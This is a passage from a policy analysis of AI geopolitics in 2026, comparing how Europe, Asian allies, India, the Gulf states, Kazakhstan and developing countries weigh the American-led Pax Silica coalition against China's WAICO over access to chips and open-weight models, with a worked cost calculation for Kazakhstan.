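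These figures give a rough idea of how far a country would fall behind if China stopped publishing open-weight models. The country could keep every model it had already downloaded and switch to American open-weight models as they overtook the Chinese ones. It would end up about six months behind instead of three, which is a modest loss for a tax office or a school system. The loss would be more serious if American companies also stopped publishing their weights, because the country's models would then fall further behind every month.

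If the coalition offers a hosted version of the best public model, the recipient gets a lead of about three months over what it could download, plus the convenience of not running the model itself. Few governments would give up an important relationship in return. The coalition has more to offer in fields where the lead is longer, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The labs' unreleased models may be further ahead.

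A country that uses an open-weight model still needs a lot of chips to run it nationwide. Models may also perform worse in daily use than on benchmarks. Recipients therefore have quite good alternatives to the coalition's models but much worse alternatives to its advanced chips, which should make chips the most valuable part of its offer.

### European allies and the "kill switch"

European governments have accepted the American offer while trying to depend on it less. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, the same month as the access ban. According to PYMNTS, citing Euronews, the ban increased European and Canadian fears that Washington has a "kill switch" and could turn off technology their economies depend on. Axios reported that the EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty.

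American officials dislike other countries' pursuit of digital sovereignty. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica for the State Department, called it "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity". He has a point about cost, since the EU's 27 countries would waste a lot of money if each built an inferior copy of an American model. But a government can reasonably pay for insurance it hopes never to use, as European states do when they store gas.

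Giambertoni (2026) is more sympathetic to Europe than Helberg is. Her RAND study, *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, examines how cooperation with Europe could serve American interests. She concludes that European scepticism about dependence on the United States is "neither irrational nor hostile" but a legitimate response to an unequal relationship that has built up over time. In her view, the two sides have working channels for dialogue, research and investment, but no durable partnership that would protect either from sudden political changes. That conclusion carries some weight because the study was written to advise Washington.

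Giambertoni also finds that Europe's bargaining power depends on how AI develops. Her four scenarios vary by whether the economic value goes to general-purpose or specialised models, and by how openly companies share advanced models. If specialised models earn most of the money, Europe's strong manufacturers and hospitals with good data presumably help it. If a few closed general models earn it, Europe has less to bargain with. In all four scenarios, it looks worthwhile to cooperate on making AI tests and standards compatible and on protecting the supply of the lithography machines that print chips.

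Lithography is Europe's strongest source of leverage because ASML is Dutch. Giambertoni considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary, but notes that they reduce the revenue that pays for research American AI hardware also depends on. The Netherlands therefore already bears part of the cost of the coalition's policy, and could fairly ask for something specific in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips.

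In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic and judge that Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence. They found that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They warn that, on its present course, Europe risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

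The EU is building shared supercomputing centres, which it calls "AI factories", and plans several much larger "gigafactories". They will run mostly on American chips, at least at first, so they would not protect Europe from a ban on chip exports. But they would let it keep running open-weight models if Washington cut off access to hosted models.

### Allies in Asia

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, all founding signatories of Pax Silica, have more reason than most European countries to worry about China, so they give up less by pledging the allegiance the coalition wants. Even so, they have not relied only on American models.

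South Korea is the clearest case of a recipient that seems willing to buy American hardware in bulk but wants to own the models that run on it. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the country's government and largest companies would get more than 260,000 of its chips. The government was already paying several Korean teams to develop national models from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated the entry from Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen model.

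Singapore's national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, and in late 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Less than a month later, Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration. If Washington demanded that members avoid Chinese models as well as Chinese-led organisations, Singapore would have to rebuild part of its programme.

### Middle powers acting together

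Countries that cannot match either leader could also cooperate with one another. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said his country was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). Five months later, at the G7 lunch in Évian, Carney agreed that the United States could take a leading role in setting AI standards, according to CNBC's sources, as cited by PYMNTS. He declined to comment publicly. The two positions are compatible, since a country can accept American leadership on standards and still want its own suppliers.

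Middle powers could pool money for data centres, buy chips as a group, or develop open models that no single government controls. Swiss public universities released one such model, Apertus, in September 2025 and made its weights and training data public. It was well behind the frontier, but a group of countries with a larger budget could do better.

Joint bargaining is probably worth more than joint research, at least in the short run. If ten countries each want 20,000 chips, each is a minor customer that Washington can easily refuse or postpone. As a group, they want 200,000 chips and may include a country whose minerals or machines Washington needs. But Washington can offer one member a better deal to leave the group, as it did for 18 close partners under the diffusion rule. A joint position lasts only if the members refuse such deals or have agreed in advance to share them.

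The group would also lack its own frontier chips, so it could not replace the coalition as a supplier. It could protect members from losing access to hosted models and might get them better terms.

### India's market

India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, while hosting a global AI summit in New Delhi, and has stayed out of the Shanghai-based WAICO. It appears to have chosen a side, but it probably gave up little by staying out of WAICO, because it already had a border dispute with China and had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020.

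The Indian government has also used Chinese technology when it could do so on its own terms. In January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host the open-weight models of the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers. No Chinese company can see what Indians ask a model running on those servers, or switch the model off. India can therefore benefit from China's open models without joining a Chinese organisation.

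The IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth more than $1 billion, rents tens of thousands of chips to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices and pays companies to train Indian models. Most of those chips are American, so the programme reduces India's dependence on foreign models more than its dependence on foreign hardware.

India's size gives it bargaining power that few other recipients have. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes India as the largest open market for the technology giants and the second-largest market for OpenAI. The paper suggests that India could use this position to demand both advanced models and the means to develop its own, perhaps on terms that would also help other developing countries.

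This is a proposal from commentators, not Indian policy. There is some reason to doubt the last part, because India won an exemption for itself in nuclear bargaining. But India does have the leverage to ask for more than subscriptions to AI products, because American AI companies need Indian users to grow and the Indian government can restrict their access to more than a billion people.

### The Gulf states

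The United Arab Emirates has come closest to accepting a conditional offer of the kind the entente strategy describes. Its leading AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. American officials objected, and in late 2023 G42 said it would phase out its Chinese hardware. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

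G42 had to make much of its concession first and then wait for the reward, which is the order that should worry a recipient most. In May 2025 the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025, 19 months after Microsoft's investment, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. G42 could accept this wait because it had plenty of money and could be fairly sure that American companies would lobby for the sales.

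The UAE and Qatar both signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, but the UAE does not appear to see itself as a grateful recipient. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios in June that his country's goal was "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He also argued that the United States benefits when others use its technology.

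The UAE's own models lend some support to this claim of autonomy. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. G42 had removed Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington, but it was still working with a Chinese model. As far as anyone knows, this was consistent with the bargain, since American officials had mainly worried about hardware and Chinese access to chips.

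Gulf governments can bargain this way because they offer money, cheap energy and land, which American companies need for data centres. A poorer country that promised to remove its Huawei equipment would have to pay for the replacement and could not count on as large a reward.

### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Explaining the policy in Shanghai on 17 July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, RUSI reports. His AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, who signed both documents, called WAICO membership strategically important because countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and the chance to shape international rules. The government offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office in Astana.

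Kazakhstan wants to keep both options open because it relies on American suppliers. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because it had to wait for an American export licence. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the state telecoms company signed agreements with Firebird, an American developer, for a $10 billion data centre site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The site is planned to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 186 megawatts of capacity ready in 2027. The two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights that Meta published.

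China's role in Kazakhstan is harder to measure, but a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI produced another national model, AlemLLM. Kazakhstan also gives teachers across the country access to OpenAI's tools. Its policy is therefore to use both Chinese and American technology, although it has no real substitute for the United States as a source of advanced chips.

Kazakhstan has something to offer both sides. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post calls it a key potential source of critical minerals, of which China is now by far the dominant supplier. Kazakhstan's membership gives WAICO a close partner of the West. Its value to both sides may explain why Washington had not acted on its draft letter against double membership by early November, though indecision in the State Department would explain the delay equally well.

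The government in Astana has not commented publicly on the letter. In *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, Allen Alekeyev thinks the government is giving Washington and Beijing different roles. It offers Washington a place to promote voluntary safety rules for AI companies, and Beijing a member for its organisation. On 6 November, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on AI security for Central Asian leaders. Alekeyev sees this as an attempt to influence rules that are still unsettled, because the chips and models will keep coming from elsewhere.

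Another article in the same newspaper, *Experts: Kazakhstan's AI Balancing Could Challenge Old Logic of Geopolitical Rivalry* (2026), goes further and suggests that AI might make openness and compatibility as important as alliances. That seems optimistic, because Kazakhstan's strategy has worked for about five months, during which neither power forced it to choose. The strategy has not yet shown that a country can stay in both groups when one of them objects.

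### Countries named as beneficiaries

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a reply to Amodei's restatement, objects that developing countries appear only as recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to distribute, although many are among the countries most exposed to AI's dangers. A hospital system with few spare beds would cope badly with an engineered disease, and a country that depends on two or three digital platforms is an easy target for hackers.

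Ryan wants the UN to start work on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed countries playing a central role in setting testing standards. The argument is practical as well as moral. Rules for dangerous AI require inspectors wherever the danger is, including in countries the coalition does not trust. They also require governments to comply, and a government is less likely to follow rules it had no part in writing.

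Ryan points out that broad negotiations can fail. States spent years negotiating inspections for the treaty that bans biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that work on verification should begin early. A supporter of the entente could reply that a small coalition can act while the UN is still drafting. A coalition could also combine the two approaches by consulting the countries it hopes to recruit before it sets the terms.

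Wiaterek and Snoeij doubt that sharing benefits will change much by itself. They point out that developing countries have often supplied genetic material for medical research without getting fair access to the resulting products, despite international agreements meant to ensure it. They expect AI benefits to become another kind of foreign aid, which the United States and China use to compete for influence. Developing countries would get some useful services but stay dependent.

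Many of these governments have chosen WAICO. Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). This diplomatic language, reported by Chinese state media, reveals little about what Ethiopia expects to get. A simpler explanation for joining is that it cost almost nothing and most African countries had no comparable American offer.

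WAICO gives its African members a formal vote, which is more than the entente strategy promises them. But China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify it, so the African members did not really set its terms either. African governments have set more of their own terms elsewhere. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and in April 2025 dozens of African governments endorsed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. Most of that money has yet to be found.

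Dependence on China carries risks too. Emily Weinstein, formerly of the US Commerce Department, told a panel that China can offer models and the infrastructure they run on for free or at much lower cost, according to Axios. She warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries depend on Chinese equipment that does not work with American systems. An African government might accept this risk if the alternative is to have no data centre. A coalition would have to offer something cheap enough to use and available soon to change that government's mind.

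### A worked judgement for Kazakhstan

Suppose Washington sends the letter and tells Kazakhstan that it must leave WAICO to stay in Pax Silica.

In the first year, Kazakhstan would receive whatever part of the Ekibastuz site opens in 2027. The plan is large, but the chips need American export licences, and the country has waited for one before. The Pax Silica declaration contains no promise of chips. Kazakhstan could prudently count on some chips arriving late in the year, but should treat the rest as uncertain.

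If Washington later cut Kazakhstan off, the country could keep the two supercomputers, the Kazakh-language models and any open-weight models it had downloaded. It would lose OpenAI's tools for teachers, and probably the supply of new chips. Whether Kazakhstan could keep using the Ekibastuz chips would depend on who owned them and whether they could run without American approval.

If Kazakhstan left WAICO to accept an American offer, it would lose the chance of a regional office and some goodwill from China, a powerful neighbour and one of its largest trading partners. It would lose much more if Washington also objected to Chinese models or equipment. China could easily replace American models, but it could replace American chips only in small numbers. The UAE is a third possible partner, since a G42 company helped develop the Kazakh-language model Sherkala, but the UAE's own advanced chips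 are American.

Whether Kazakhstan should comply depends mostly on what Washington would take away if it refused. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that membership of Pax Silica is worth 5 to Kazakhstan and the supply of American chips 60, and that leaving WAICO would mean a loss of 20. If Washington would withdraw only the membership, Kazakhstan should stay in both groups and accept expulsion from Pax Silica if it comes, because it would lose 5 instead of 20. If Washington would also cut off the chips, Kazakhstan would lose 65, and ignoring the letter makes sense only if the chance that Washington acts on it is below 20/65, or about 31%.

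That calculation assumes that Kazakhstan will keep getting the chips if it complies. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Washington would stop the chips anyway, for an unrelated reason. Complying then costs 20 plus a quarter of 60, which is 35. Ignoring the letter costs 65 if Washington acts on it and 15 on average if it does not, so Kazakhstan should ignore it if the chance that Washington acts is below 40%. The leader's threats therefore weaken as it becomes less reliable.

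| Question for Washington | Answer that favours accepting | Answer that favours hedging | Answer that favours refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What arrives in the first year? | Licensed chips, with quantities and dates in writing | Chips "subject to review" | Meetings and investment forums |
| What can Kazakhstan keep if cut off? | Chips that it owns and can run without approval | Some of its own chips and some hosted services | Only services that Washington can switch off |
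| What must it give up? | WAICO membership alone | Terms that are unclear about Chinese models and equipment | Most Chinese technology |
| What happens if it says no? | It loses its chip licences | Washington does not say | It loses only its membership |

For now, Kazakhstan should hedge, because Washington has not formally asked for anything or promised any chips in return. It would lose little by doing so. China ratified the WAICO agreement only in November, so Kazakhstan can probably still delay its own ratification, and a state that has not ratified does not have to give a year's notice to leave. In the meantime, Kazakhstan should try to own the chips at Ekibastuz outright and keep copies of the best open-weight models on its own machines.

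Kazakhstan should accept if Washington puts the licences in writing, delivers a substantial share of the chips before Kazakhstan has to leave WAICO, and lets it keep using Chinese open-weight models. It should refuse if the demand extends to ordinary trade in Chinese technology, or if refusing would lose it only a seat at Pax Silica meetings.
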